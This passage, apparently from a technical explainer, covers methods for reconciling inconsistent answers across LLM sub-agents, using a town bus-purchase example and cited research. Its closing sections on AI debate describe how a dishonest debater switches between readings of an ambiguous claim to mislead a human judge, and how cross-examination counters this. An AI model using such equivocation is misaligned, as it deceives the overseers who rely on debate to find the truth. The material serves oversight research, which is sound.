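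*The Shadow Price of Reasoning* (2026) finds the right price by repeatedly halving a range that runs from zero to a price so high that no question gets any computation. If total demand at the midpoint is over budget, the search keeps the upper half of the range, and if some budget is left, it keeps the lower half. This works because demand falls steadily as the price rises, so one price uses the budget exactly. *ZEBRA* (2026) uses a similar search to set fixed allotments for the stages of a multi-agent job before it starts. In *Online Linear Programming for Multi-Objective Routing in LLM Serving* (2026), requests reach an AI service continuously, so the system keeps adjusting its prices for memory and processing capacity and compares the value of each new request with the price of the resources it would use.

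The town's demand falls in steps, because buses can only be bought whole. Suppose the basic plan of 12 buses, 12 chargers and depot works costs 11.5 million dollars, and the town is considering two additions. Two spare buses with chargers would cost 1.6 million and bring 3.2 million in benefits, or 2 dollars per dollar spent. A better power connection would cost 0.5 million and bring 0.6 million in benefits, or 1.20 dollars per dollar spent.

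| Benefit required per dollar | Additions that qualify | Total cost (million dollars) |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 1.20 | Spare buses and power connection | 13.6 |
| Between 1.20 and 2.00 | Spare buses | 13.1 |
| More than 2.00 | Neither | 11.5 |

The town could afford the basic plan with the power connection, which would cost exactly 12 million dollars. But no price leads to that plan, because any price low enough to include the connection also includes the spare buses. Even one spare would exceed the budget, bringing the total to 12.3 million. Raising the price until the plan fits leaves half a million dollars unspent and the town without an improvement it could have afforded.

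When the required benefit is exactly 2 dollars, buying the spares is no better or worse than leaving them out, so the adviser could decide at random. *UtilityBench* (2026) applies this idea to a model that may wrongly refuse only a limited number of questions. It proves that such a limit is equivalent to a fixed penalty for each unnecessary refusal, provided the model can randomize so that the expected number of these refusals matches the limit. A 31% chance of buying the spares would give the town an expected cost of 12 million dollars, but the council makes this purchase only once, so it would spend either 11.5 million or 13.1 million. Over thousands of small decisions about computation, the differences would largely average out.

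The adviser can fix the example by noticing the unspent half million and asking which additions would fit. When a report has only a few branches, it may be even easier to ask each branch for several priced options and compare all the combinations, as Lu and colleagues do. Three options each for buses, chargers and depot works make only 27 combinations.

Prices also need a common measure of benefit. Accuracy is that measure when the resource is computation, but the council would have to decide how much a spare bus is worth compared with a better power connection. Prices also can't ensure that the branches' choices are consistent. If the buses branch and the charging branch applied a price separately, one might drop the spare buses while the other kept their chargers, so the adviser has to treat each bus and its charger as one purchase.

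### Choices the adviser cannot make yet

All these methods require the adviser to notice what the branches share. The orchestrator is better placed than any branch to do this, because it can compare the subquestions and see that both buses and chargers depend on the fleet size. It can also ask the council how many spares it wants. But an instruction to cover every ambiguous decision does not identify those decisions.

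Even when the adviser notices a choice, it may be too early to make it. A branch may discover something that forces the others to revise their work, such as a depot with room for only 12 buses. In Bui and colleagues' results, the coordinator's first plan was workable for 111 of the 180 trips (61.7%) and the rest needed at least one change, which gives some idea of how often this can happen.

SquidAgent avoids some of this trouble by dividing a task into stages. Before writing conventions for a later stage, the orchestrator reads the full results of the earlier work that stage depends on. The town's adviser could finish the depot branch first, learn that there is room for 12 buses, and then set the fleet size for the other branches. This takes longer because the other branches have to wait. If the total can be calculated from a price per bus, the adviser can avoid the wait by asking for that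 price and choosing the number of buses at the end.

The methods also differ in how isolated they keep the branches. With a fixed allotment or a short convention block, a checker needs only the branch's work and the instructions that all branches received. With a ledger, the checker also needs to know what the other branches had spent when that branch made its decisions. A decision to buy cheaper buses might look like poor judgement until the checker learns that the depot branch had already committed money to a roof.

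Copying the orchestrator's whole conversation to every worker can pass on opinions as well as conventions. If the mayor has told the adviser that the town should buy the buses, all five branches receive that opinion. Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that a user's suggestion of a wrong answer misled the model much less when it answered each subquestion in a new context. Sending only a convention block would give the branches the fleet size without the mayor's opinion, but each branch would have to work out again whatever else the adviser already knew.

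## How does a reconciliation pass repair branches that disagree?

An adviser who did not settle the fleet size in advance can still correct the report with a reconciliation pass, a step that finds conflicts between the branches' finished answers and changes the answers to remove them. Suppose this time the buses and charging branches both planned for 12 buses, while the routes branch planned for 15. The routes branch assumed that buses charge only overnight and calculated that three would run out of power by mid-afternoon, so three more would have to take over.

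### The steps, worked on the bus report

1. List what each answer commits the report to. The buses branch commits it to 12 buses at 700,000 dollars each, the charging branch to 12 charging places and electricity at the overnight price, and the routes branch to 15 buses and the present timetable.
2. Find the conflicts. The town cannot run 15 buses if it buys 12.
3. Choose which commitment stands. The figure of 12 came from the wording of the council's question and the figure of 15 from a calculation, which favours 15. But 15 buses with chargers would bring the total to 13.9 million dollars, even if the depot works cost no more than before. The adviser therefore keeps 12.
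4. Redo everything that rested on the rejected commitment. The routes branch can no longer say that the town can run its present timetable. The emissions branch had assumed that electric buses would cover all the present mileage, so its figure has to be worked out again too. The cost of the buses stands.

Redoing the work can create new conflicts. With only 12 buses, the routes branch might keep to the timetable by charging some of them at midday, when electricity costs 18 cents per kilowatt-hour, but the charging branch had assumed 10 cents. The adviser has to repeat the steps until a round turns up no conflicts, or stop after a set number of rounds and report any conflicts that remain.

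The last step is the easiest to skip. An adviser, or a model told to make the chapters consistent, could just change "15" to "12" in the routes chapter. The report would read smoothly, but its timetable would still need three buses that the town does not have. This is worse than leaving the conflict visible, because a councillor who saw both numbers would at least ask about them. Similarly, some changes in CooperBench merged cleanly but still failed because the agents' designs were incompatible.

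### Recording what each conclusion rests on

To redo the right work, the adviser has to know which conclusions depended on the rejected assumption. Truth maintenance systems are programs that keep this kind of record. *An Architectural Approach to Ensuring Consistency in Hierarchical Execution* (Wray and Laird, 2003) explains that such a system accepts assumptions without a stated reason but stores conclusions with their reasons. When a reason no longer holds, the system withdraws the conclusion.

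Wray and Laird studied how this can go wrong in agents that divide a task into subtasks. In one of their examples, a simulated fighter pilot counts the aircraft in the area and chooses a defensive attack if the enemy has more. Suppose an enemy plane then leaves, making the numbers equal. The pilot should switch to an offensive attack, but the subtask stored its count as an assumption, with no link to the planes it had counted, so nothing prompts the agent to count again. Similarly, if a branch writes "15 buses" without recording why, nothing prompts the adviser to revise that number when the reason for it changes.

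In 1986, the computer scientist Johan de Kleer developed a version called assumption-based truth maintenance, which suits question trees particularly well. It labels each conclusion with the assumptions it rests on. The bus report's labels might look like this.

| Conclusion | Assumptions it rests on |
|---|---|
| The buses cost 8.4 million dollars | 12 buses |
| The chargers cost 1.2 million dollars | 12 buses |
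| The depot works cost 1.9 million dollars | None about the fleet |
| The town can run its present timetable | 15 buses, overnight charging |
| Electricity costs 10 cents | Overnight charging |

When the system combines conclusions, it also combines their labels. The total of 11.5 million dollars therefore depends on buying 12 buses. The claim that the town can run its present timetable for 11.5 million would depend on buying both 12 and 15 buses, and on overnight charging. The system has recorded that the two fleet sizes are incompatible, so it discards the claim. The two results can stay in the file separately, but nobody can combine them by accident.

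A label can also hold alternatives. If the routes branch finds that 12 buses would be enough with midday charging, the timetable's label becomes "15 buses and overnight charging, or 12 buses and midday charging". The adviser can then compare complete plans before choosing, instead of picking a fleet size and sending branches back to work out the consequences. But the number of combinations grows quickly. Ten choices with two options each allow 1,024, though a system needs to keep only those that some conclusion depends on.

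Labels also work only for assumptions that a branch identifies. If the buses branch had assumed 12 buses without identifying that as an assumption, its cost would have an empty label, and the system would combine that cost with the 15-bus timetable without flagging a conflict.

### Giving up as little as possible

Labels show which conclusions fit together but not which combination to prefer. One way to choose is to give each claim a weight and reject the claims with the smallest total weight. Computer scientists call this weighted partial maximum satisfiability, or weighted MaxSAT. As *Reliable Reasoning with Large Language Models via Preference-Based Maximum Satisfiability* (2026) sets it out, the problem has hard clauses, which every solution must satisfy, and soft clauses, which a solution may break at a price. If wⱼ is the weight of soft clause *j*, and vⱼ is 1 when the solution breaks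 it and 0 otherwise, a solver looks for the solution that makes

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + wₘvₘ

as small as possible.

Suppose it turns out that the depot can't charge buses at midday. The adviser makes the 12 million dollar limit a hard clause, then gives a weight of 5 to the claim that the town will keep its present timetable and a weight of 3 to the claim that this timetable takes 15 buses. The limit and the two claims can't all hold, because the town can't afford 15 buses. The solver rejects the lower-weight claim, so the report concludes that 12 buses can run the present timetable. The report is now consistent, but this conclusion is wrong if the routes branch calculated correctly.

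The solver does the arithmetic reliably, but its result depends on the weights, and the mistake here was to weigh a preference against a finding. The council would like to keep the timetable, whereas the need for 15 buses follows from batteries and distances. An adviser who makes that need a hard clause gets a more useful answer, which is that the town must cut its timetable or spend more.

According to the survey *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025), a 2021 system called BeliefBank stored a language model's answers and used a weighted MaxSAT solver to flip those that clashed with others. People had to supply the rules linking the answers. *Enhancing Self-Consistency and Performance of Pre-Trained Language Models through Natural Language Inference* (Mitchell, Noh and colleagues, 2022) removed that need with a system called ConCoRD. In ConCoRD, one model proposes several answers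 to each question with a probability for each, and a second model estimates which answers contradict or imply one another. A solver then picks one answer per question.

In ConCoRD's example, the first model's most probable answer is Tbilisi for both the capital of Afghanistan and the capital of Georgia. Suppose it gives Tbilisi 60% and Kabul 40% for Afghanistan, and Tbilisi 90% for Georgia, and that the second model assigns 90% confidence to the claim that Tbilisi cannot be both. ConCoRD scores a pair of answers by multiplying their odds, where a probability *p* has odds p/(1 − p). If the two answers contradict each other, it also multiplies the score by one minus the second model's confidence in the contradiction.

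| Capital of Afghanistan | Capital of Georgia | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tbilisi | Tbilisi | 1.5 × 9 × 0.1 | 1.35 |
| Kabul | Tbilisi | 0.67 × 9 | 6.00 |
| Tbilisi | Another city | 1.5 × 0.11 | 0.17 |

The reconciliation pass selects Kabul, although the first model assigned it a lower probability, because the model's confidence about Georgia was much higher. Taking logarithms turns these products into sums, which is the form a MaxSAT solver requires.

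Mitchell and colleagues tested ConCoRD on yes-or-no questions about 85 subjects, such as whether a lion can drink liquids. With the model Macaw-Large, the share of relevant logical rules that the answers obeyed rose from 83.5% to 92.0%. The F1 score, which measures accuracy by penalizing both missed and mistaken "yes" answers, rose from 0.831 to 0.914. Replacing the estimated relations with the hand-collected rules raised consistency slightly, to 93.4%, but lowered F1 to 0.862. Accuracy can fall as consistency rises because forcing answers to fit a rule can change a right answer to match a wrong one.

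These models are far behind current ones, so the percentages matter less than the pattern. Consistency and accuracy often improve together, but the most consistent set of answers was not the most accurate.

### Finding the clash and repairing it

Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, tested a procedure similar to the one in the bus example. They wrote 390 case files on subjects such as scheduling and access control, each with several related questions. For each question, a model had to say whether the file proved a statement, disproved it or left it unknown.

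After each answer, the model translates its commitments into a logical formula, and a solver checks whether all the commitments so far can be true together. If they can't, the solver identifies a group that conflicts. The model then tries to fix the conflict by changing or weakening its latest answer, or by withdrawing an earlier one. If several repairs work, the procedure uses the one that withdraws the fewest earlier commitments. After two failed attempts, the model drops the new commitment and answers "unknown".

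The table gives the results for the model DeepSeek-R1.

| Method | Answers correct | Sets of answers without a contradiction | Time, compared with direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer to each question | 80% | 56% | 1.00 |
| Written reasoning for each question | 84% | 60% | 1.16 |
| Majority vote over 20 attempts at each question | 86% | 63% | 2.75 |
| Solver check | 82% | 88% | 1.30 |
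| Solver check and repair | 85% | 94% | 1.55 |

The second column of figures was bound to improve somewhat, because the procedure repairs answers using the same kind of test that scores them. Accuracy, a more independent measure, was 5 percentage points higher with repair than with direct answers, but 1 point lower than with voting. Removing contradictions therefore seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, but the separate answers still need to be right.

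Most of the gain came from the check. Averaged over five models, the share of contradiction-free sets rose from 52% to 84% with the check alone, to 88% when the model could also retry, and to 91% when the solver identified the clashing commitments for the model.

The size of the gain is uncertain because the reported figures appear inconsistent. The check alone replaces a clashing answer with "unknown", so it could produce consistent sets by answering fewer questions. Salla and colleagues report that the share of "unknown" answers hardly changed. But in a second set of results for DeepSeek-R1, the check raised the share of contradiction-free sets from 62% to 92%. Each set has about five questions, so replacing even one answer per repaired set should have raised the share of "unknown" answers by about 6 points, but the reported rise was 1 point.

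A town report would also be harder to translate into logic than these case files. Salla and colleagues found that the model translated 91% to 95% of commitments correctly, depending on the subject. At 93% accuracy, and if errors are independent, the model would translate a report with 40 commitments without error only about 5% of the time.

The preference for keeping earlier commitments also lets the order in which the adviser reads the branches influence the repair, even though that order is no evidence of which figure is right. If the adviser reads the buses branch first, 12 buses becomes the earlier commitment and 15 the one to change. Reading the routes branch first would favour 15.

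### Why voting question by question fails

Voting made DeepSeek-R1's separate answers more accurate but left more than a third of the answer sets contradictory. Greater accuracy does not fix this, because a vote can produce a contradiction even when every voter is consistent.

Suppose the adviser asks three copies of a model to judge a draft plan. Let P be "12 buses can run the current timetable" and Q be "the plan costs at most 12 million dollars". The plan is acceptable only if both are true.

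| | P | Q | P and Q |
|---|---|---|---|
| First copy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second copy | Yes | No | No |
| Third copy | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each copy's answers are consistent, but the majority accepts P, accepts Q and denies that both are true. Legal scholars noticed the same pattern in courts with several judges. A majority of judges may find that there was a valid contract, and a majority may find that the defendant broke it, while a majority also finds the defendant not liable.

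List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating sets of judgments*, proved that other voting rules cannot escape the problem either. They considered at least two voters judging at least P, Q, "P and Q" and its denial. They asked for a rule that meets three conditions:

- Universal domain: the rule works for any combination of views, as long as each voter's own views are rational.
- Anonymity: it makes no difference which voter holds which views.
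- Systematicity: the group's verdict on a statement depends only on the votes on that statement, in the same way for every statement.

The group's verdicts must also be rational in the same sense as the voters'. The group must accept each statement or its denial (completeness), never accept both (consistency), and accept whatever follows from the statements it accepts (deductive closure). List and Pettit proved that no rule meets all these requirements.

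The table of three copies proves it for three voters. P, Q and the denial of "P and Q" each have two supporters. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters can matter, so the group must accept all three statements or reject all three. If it accepts them, P and Q together imply "P and Q", which the group has denied. If it rejects them, completeness requires it to accept "P and Q", which implies P, which the group has rejected. Adding voters in pairs, one who accepts both P and Q and one who rejects both, extends the argument to any larger odd number. With an even number, a tie between "P and Q" and its denial causes the contradiction.

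To escape, a group must give up one of the requirements.

| Requirement given up | What the adviser could do | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Universal domain | Bring the voters' views closer together before the vote | They may not converge, and discussion ends their isolation |
| Anonymity | Let one voter decide | The others' evidence may count for nothing |
| Systematicity | Vote on P and Q, then work out "P and Q" from the result | The outcome depends on which statements count as premises |
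| Completeness | Accept only statements with very large majorities | Some questions stay open |
| Consistency | Accept every majority verdict and all that follows from it | The report contradicts itself |
| Deductive closure | Accept the majority verdicts but draw no conclusions from them | Nobody can act on the report |

List and Pettit call the last two unattractive. Giving up completeness works if the required majority is large enough. *The theory of judgment aggregation* (List 2009) bases the threshold on the size of the largest group of statements that clash only when all are taken together. For a group of three, more than two-thirds of voters must support a statement. Three majorities of that size always share at least one voter, so three clashing statements could all pass only if some voter believed all three. With three copies of a model, this means requiring unanimity.

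For a report, voting on the premises is usually better. The copies can vote on whether 12 buses can run the timetable and on the cost, and the adviser can work out the rest. But this needs agreement on what the premises are, and List notes that whoever sets the order in which a group considers statements can influence the result.

List also describes rules that choose the consistent set of verdicts with the fewest disagreements with the voters. These rules resemble weighted MaxSAT because they can reject a claim that has majority support if it fits badly with the rest. They don't always produce a single answer. In the example, accepting both P and Q, accepting only P and accepting only Q each produce four disagreements, so the adviser still needs a way to break the tie.

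### Dividing the claims into two camps

Coherence-driven inference starts from how claims fit together rather than how likely each one is. Philosophers and psychologists have used it since the 1990s to model how people weigh evidence, but they usually had to specify the relations between claims by hand. *Neurosymbolic artificial intelligence via large language models and coherence-driven inference* (Huntsman and Thomas, 2025) uses a language model to specify them instead.

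The model draws a graph in which each claim is a point. It joins related claims with a line, weighted +1 if they are consistent and −1 if they are not. A program then divides the claims into an accepted group and a rejected group. The division's coherence is

−(sum of the weights on all lines between the two groups)

so a good division puts conflicting claims on opposite sides and keeps claims that support each other together.

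Three claims from the bus report are that the town has 12 buses, that it has 15, and that the timetable uses 15 buses a day. The first is inconsistent with the other two, which are consistent with each other. Separating it from them cuts two lines of −1, for a score of −(−1 − 1) = 2. Any other division scores 0. The best division therefore puts 12 buses on one side and 15 on the other, a disagreement the adviser already knew about. The score is the same whichever side the adviser accepts.

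The score for dividing claims into two sides doesn't determine which side to accept. The usual rule is to give priority to direct observations and firm findings. Huntsman, in *Automatic coherence-driven inference on arguments*, applied the method to the transcript of a meeting about the war in Ukraine. For the six most closely connected claims, the best division scored 3, and moving one claim to the other side lowered the score to 1. Huntsman then accepted the side whose claims seemed less speculative, without using the score to choose between them.

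Huntsman and Thomas tested whether models could draw the graph correctly. They generated 76 sets of 5 to 23 artificial claims, similar to "the living room is hot", for which the right graph was known. OpenAI's o1-mini scored 0.90 out of 1 when about a fifth of the pairs were related, but 0.69 when about three-quarters were. Newer models would probably do better. The test measured whether the model found the relations between claims, not whether the claims were true.

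A small example in the same paper shows why that matters. It has nine claims about Dutch cities, and four ways of dividing them tie for the best score. All four put "The Hague is the capital" with "Parliament is in The Hague", and put "Amsterdam is the capital" on the opposite side. Amsterdam is actually the capital and parliament sits in The Hague, so none of the four accepts both true claims. The division that accepts both scores slightly lower, because a capital and a parliament in different cities look like a poor fit.

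The bus report could go wrong in the same way. If four branches assume 12 buses and one finds that the town needs 15, the finding looks like an outlier. But copies of one model tend to share defaults, so four matching assumptions may be no stronger evidence than one.

### The cost of comparing pairs

The simplest way to look for conflicts is to compare every pair of branches. For *n* branches, this takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, so five branches need 10 and 20 branches need 190.

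Comparing individual commitments is much more work. If each of the 20 branches makes 10 commitments, there are 19,000 pairs from different branches. A model can check that many, but if it wrongly reported a conflict in 1% of them, the adviser would get 190 false alarms.

Sorting the commitments by subject avoids most of this. If each branch lists the fleet size it used, the adviser can scan 20 entries in one column and see that one differs. This also works for prices, dates and definitions. The lists must be complete, so someone who didn't answer the branch should probably compile its list from the working, where an implicit choice such as "14 chargers" is at least visible.

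Comparing pairs also misses conflicts among three claims, as when three branches each spend 5 million dollars under a 12 million dollar limit. Similarly, the town can't keep the present timetable, need 15 buses for it, and spend at most 12 million dollars, but any two of these claims are compatible. If the present timetable needs 15 buses, the town could keep it by spending more, or stay within the limit by running a smaller one. Comparing only the timetable with the limit would reveal no problem, because neither claim includes the need for 15 buses.

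Checking groups of three would catch this, but 20 branches form 1,140 such groups, and some conflicts involve four or more claims. A solver can instead test all the commitments at once, as in the work of Salla and colleagues, but the commitments are difficult to put into logical form. Huntsman had hoped that language models could write weighted MaxSAT problems directly, but found this "very finicky" and went back to asking a model several times for a graph of pairs. In the bus report, such a graph would mark each pair among the timetable, the 15 buses and the spending limit as consistent.

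## What does asking the same question again in a fresh context reveal?

A reconciliation pass compares what the branches have already written, so it can miss an implicit choice that shows up in only one of them. The adviser can get something to compare that choice with by running a consistency re-query, which means putting the same question, or a logically linked one, to a fresh context and checking whether the answer stays the same.

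Suppose the adviser gives the charging question to two new copies of the model. One prices chargers for 14 buses and the other for 12. The adviser can see from the difference that the question doesn't specify the number of buses, and can ask the council how many it wants. The copies need fresh contexts because a model that can see its first answer may repeat it.

### How many times should the adviser ask?

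Suppose a question has two reasonable readings, and each copy takes one of them with probability p and the other with probability 1 − p. As with branches that choose independently, r copies all agree with probability pʳ + (1 − p)ʳ. In every other case the adviser sees both readings, so

P(both readings appear) = 1 − pʳ − (1 − p)ʳ

If a model chooses one of two options with probability 0.8 and an adviser asks the same question five times, each in a fresh context, the chance of seeing both options is 1 − 0.328 − 0.0003, or 67%. If the probability is 0.95, the chance is only 23%.

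| How often a copy takes the commoner reading | 2 copies | 5 copies | 10 copies | 20 copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% | 99.8% | over 99.9% |
| 80% | 32% | 67% | 89% | 99% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 23% | 40% | 64% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% | 10% | 18% |

The adviser needs 14 copies to have a 95% chance of seeing both readings when p is 0.8, and 59 when p is 0.95. Asking again therefore takes many more copies to reveal a strong default than to reveal a choice that often varies between copies.

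Strong defaults can still cause conflicts. If the buses branch always plans for 12 and the charging branch always plans for 14, the adviser could repeat either question a hundred times and get the same answer each time. Repetition also doesn't reveal a mistake that every copy makes, and copies of one model often make the same mistakes.

The adviser also has to decide what to compare. Two copies might both plan for 14 buses but report different totals because they found different charger prices. Asking each copy how many buses it assumed would avoid that confusion, but an adviser would only ask if they already suspected the fleet size was a problem. Repeating the whole charging question can expose a choice nobody had thought of, as long as someone reads the working as well as the total.

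### Asking a narrower question

Once the answers differ, repeating the question mostly produces the same mix of answers. A narrower question can help decide between them. The lead agent in *PARSER*, which never sees the document, works this way. In each round it sends its questions to all the sub-agents, and each returns a quotation and an answer from its own piece of the document, or "Unknown". The lead agent uses these replies to write its next questions.

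In the *L'Oiseau Blanc* example, the user asked which "French ace pilot and adventurer" flew the aircraft. The lead agent's first question left out that description. Its next two questions each paired the description with one of the remaining candidates, Charles Nungesser or François Coli. One sub-agent found a passage describing Nungesser in those words, while others found Coli described as a pilot and navigator. These questions worked because they were about what distinguished the two men.

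In the failure over Princess Elene of Georgia, the lead agent could have asked a similar question, because it already had the names of her father, Heraclius II, and her son, Solomon II, but it did not. One sub-agent mistook another woman for Elene. A second found that Solomon's father was Prince Archil of Imereti, the right answer. The lead agent chose the mistaken reply, which was more direct. Asking for the husband of "Elene, daughter of Heraclius II" would probably have exposed the mistake, because the sub-agent reading about the other woman would have had a reason to answer "Unknown".

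With the small model Qwen3.5-9B in the lead role, the system averaged 86.8% on questions that need facts from several articles hidden in documents of 7,000 to 896,000 tokens. The much larger DeepSeek-V4-Pro averaged 80.5% when it read each document whole, and the best system that read in order and kept notes averaged 80.1%. But these figures do not show how much the system gains from resolving conflicts, because it uses many of its follow-up questions only to look up the next fact, such as a film director's date of birth once it knows who the director is.

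### Asking linked questions

The adviser can also compare answers to different questions that are logically related. Suppose one copy gives a 70% chance that the depot works will finish by June, and another gives a 50% chance that they will not. The two chances add up to 120% instead of 100%, so the adviser can tell before June that at least one is wrong.

In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) used ten checks of this kind on models that predict real events. They asked each model the questions separately and then compared its answers. Three of the checks would look like this in the bus report.

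| Check | Rule | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | The chances of an event and of its opposite add up to 100% | 70% that the depot is ready by June means 30% that it is not |
| Consequence | If one event guarantees another, it cannot be more likely | "Ready by May" cannot be more likely than "ready by June" |
| Conditional | The chance of A, times the chance of B given A, equals the chance of both | 80% that the power connection is on time, and 90% that the buses then start on time, means 72% for both |

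Models vary a little from run to run, so a check that demanded exact agreement would fail almost everything. Paleka and colleagues instead measured an inconsistency by the profit that a gambler could guarantee by betting against the forecasts. If a model gives an event probability a and its opposite probability b, the measure is

V = −2 ln(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b))

where ln is the natural logarithm. V is zero when a and b add up to 1. Forecasts of 50% and 51% give a V of about 0.0001, which hardly counts. Forecasts of 50% and 60% give about 0.01, the level at which the researchers counted a check as failed. Forecasts of 89% and 1% are also ten points off, but they give about 0.057, because the measure treats the same gap as more serious near certainty. The two forecasts for the depot give 0.043, a clear failure.

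The researchers tested eight models, most of them on 5,000 sets of linked questions, and compared consistency with accuracy once the outcomes were known. More consistent forecasters were generally more accurate. For some checks, including the conditional one, the correlation was above 0.9, but others revealed little about accuracy. Paleka and colleagues then tried to make a forecaster consistent by adjusting its answers to linked questions. It did better on the checks used for the adjustment but not on other checks, and its forecasts became no more accurate. So when a check fails, it is better to look at the depot schedule again than to change 70% to 60% and 50% to 40%.

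### When the answerer may be dishonest

Asking again becomes harder when the answerer wants to mislead. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed AI debate in 2018 as a way to get true answers from systems that know more than the people judging them. Two AI systems argue for different answers in front of a human judge, who may be unable to answer the question alone. The honest debater can keep pointing to the faulty part of the other's argument until the disagreement is small enough to judge. A debate follows one path down a question tree instead of answering every branch.

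*Writeup*, by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, describes tests of this idea at OpenAI in the second half of 2019, with people playing the debaters. The researchers used tricky physics questions, such as whether the water level changes when a floating ice cube with an air bubble inside it melts. They wanted judges to pick the right answer over 90% of the time after at most 10 minutes. In free discussion, the dishonest debater could dodge questions and steer attention away from weak points. The researchers therefore limited each round to a single claim from the previous one, and the judge decided the debate on the final, narrow claim.

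The new rules created a problem that also occurs in question trees. A short claim can have several meanings when it is separated from the argument around it. In a question tree, this ambiguity leads honest branches to make different implicit choices. In a debate, a dishonest debater can exploit it.

In this trick, the dishonest debater argues that Y is true because X is true and implies Y. But X is ambiguous, and the reading that is true doesn't imply Y, while the reading that would imply Y is false. The debater defends the true reading when the opponent attacks X, then switches to the false one when the opponent attacks the step from X to Y.

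In one physics debate, X was the claim that an iceberg's displacement increases when trapped air escapes from it, and Y was the claim that water would spill over the edge of the tub. The remaining ice does sink lower and displace more water. But water would spill only if the ice and air together had displaced less before the air escaped, and they had not. The honest debater could explain this, but only within 250 characters and to a judge who was new to the subject.

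### What does "between 5 and 10" mean?

Barnes and colleagues illustrate their solution with prime numbers. There are eight primes up to 20, but the dishonest debater claims nine. The next round covers the numbers up to 10, which include four primes (2, 3, 5 and 7), but the dishonest debater claims five. To reach five, the debater can count three primes up to 5 and two "between 5 and 10". The second count is correct only if "between" includes 5.

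| Meaning of "between 5 and 10" | Are there two primes? | Do the two counts add up to the number of primes up to 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 5 is included | Yes, 5 and 7 | No, because 5 is in both counts |
| 5 is left out | No, only 7 | Yes |

Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but without a fixed meaning, the dishonest debater can wait to see which part the opponent attacks and then choose the meaning that supports that part.

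Cross-examination removes this advantage. The honest debater questions a copy of the opponent from when it made the claim, before it could know which part would be attacked. In the example, the honest debater asks what "between 5 and 10" means in terms of <, > and =. The copy replies that it means more than 5 and at most 10, so the honest debater attacks the claim that there are two such primes. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have attacked the addition instead. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can show the judge the contradiction.

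A dishonest debater can also refuse to give a clear answer, for example by saying that the question is badly framed. The honest debater can quote that reply if the opponent later relies on the claim. Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination helped in several practice debates, but they give no success rates. They thought a mix of evasion and inconsistency might still defeat it. The honest debater also has to know what to ask, and someone who had not noticed the ambiguity in "between" would have no reason to ask about it.

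It is easy to make an earlier copy of a language model by removing the later messages from its context. For human debaters, the researchers suggested, but had not tested, teams of two in which one partner leaves the room and later answers from the notes taken up to the relevant point.

The researchers also worried about training AI debaters under these rules. A dishonest debater does best if its answers match those of its own copies but its opponent can't predict them. When the opponent is another copy of the same model, anything that helps the debater's own copies predict its answers also helps the opponent. The researchers thought this game might have no equilibrium, meaning no pair of strategies where neither side could do better by changing its strategy alone, so training might never settle.

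### Why separation makes lying harder

The theory of computation describes precisely what cross-examination adds. PSPACE is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length n, such as n² or n³. For example, a computer can work out who wins a game with short matches by trying every sequence of moves. This may take extremely long, but the computer only has to remember the sequence it is trying. A debate that a judge can read in full is a game of this kind, so ordinary debate cannot settle any problem outside PSPACE.

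NEXP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time, such as 2ⁿ steps. The proof may be exponentially long, so no judge could read it. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and researchers generally believe it contains much more.

Suppose the debaters disagree about the result of a computation with 2ⁿ steps. The honest debater asks what state the computer was in halfway through. If the final result is wrong, one half must contain a mistake, and the honest debater picks that half and asks again. After n rounds only one step remains, and the judge can check it. A computation of about a million steps takes 20 rounds.

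This works only if a debater can write down each state in full. For harder problems, a single state may be too long for the judge to read, so the dishonest debater describes it vaguely. The description can then fit the first half of the computation under one interpretation and the second half under another, just as "between 5 and 10" did.

With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a separate copy for a single digit of the state at a given step. The copy does not know which half is in dispute, so it cannot tailor its answer to the dispute. If the copies answer consistently, their answers determine every digit of every state without anyone writing the states out, and the honest debater can then find the half with the mistake. Repeated questions will expose any inconsistency. Barnes and colleagues proved that cross-examination raises the power of debate from PSPACE to NEXP. Their argument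 assumes that each debater knows everything the other knows, so the honest one can predict the copies' answers.

Complexity theorists had found the same jump decades earlier in a setting without debate. In work published in 1992, Shamir proved that a checker with limited time can verify anything in PSPACE by questioning a single, all-powerful prover. Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved in 1990 that the checker can verify anything in NEXP by questioning two provers who cannot communicate. Similarly, police officers interview suspects separately so that neither can fit a story to the other's answer.

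### Checking a single step

These theorems allow the debaters unlimited computing power, which no real system has. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents debates in which the honest side needs little more computation than it would take to solve the problem, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The paper calls these debates doubly efficient because the judge also does little work.

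They consider a set of instructions that takes T steps to carry out, some of which call for a human judgement. Their protocol with cross-examination has three parts:

1. Debater A writes out a full record of the T steps.
2. Debater B names one step that A got wrong and the earlier entries that the step depends on.
3. The judge reads only those entries and checks that step.

B will find no error in a correct record. If A's final answer is wrong, at least one step must be wrong, and B can find it by repeating the computation. The written record replaces the earlier copy because A commits to every entry before learning which one B will choose. The debaters' work grows roughly in proportion to T, but the number of human judgements stays fixed however long the record is. In the protocol without cross-examination, the judge's work also depends on how much memory the computation uses, since the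 judge has to read whole states.

In the bus report, B could point to the line that multiplies the price of a charger by 14 and the line that orders 12 buses. The judge would read two lines instead of 200 pages, which is attractive for a question tree because only B has to see the whole report. But the instructions must require every branch to use the same fleet size. Otherwise neither line breaks a rule, and B has no error to report.

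The guarantee covers only reasoning that a person could check from start to finish, given enough time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) describes this narrower range of problems as the tradeoff for dropping the assumption of unlimited computing power.

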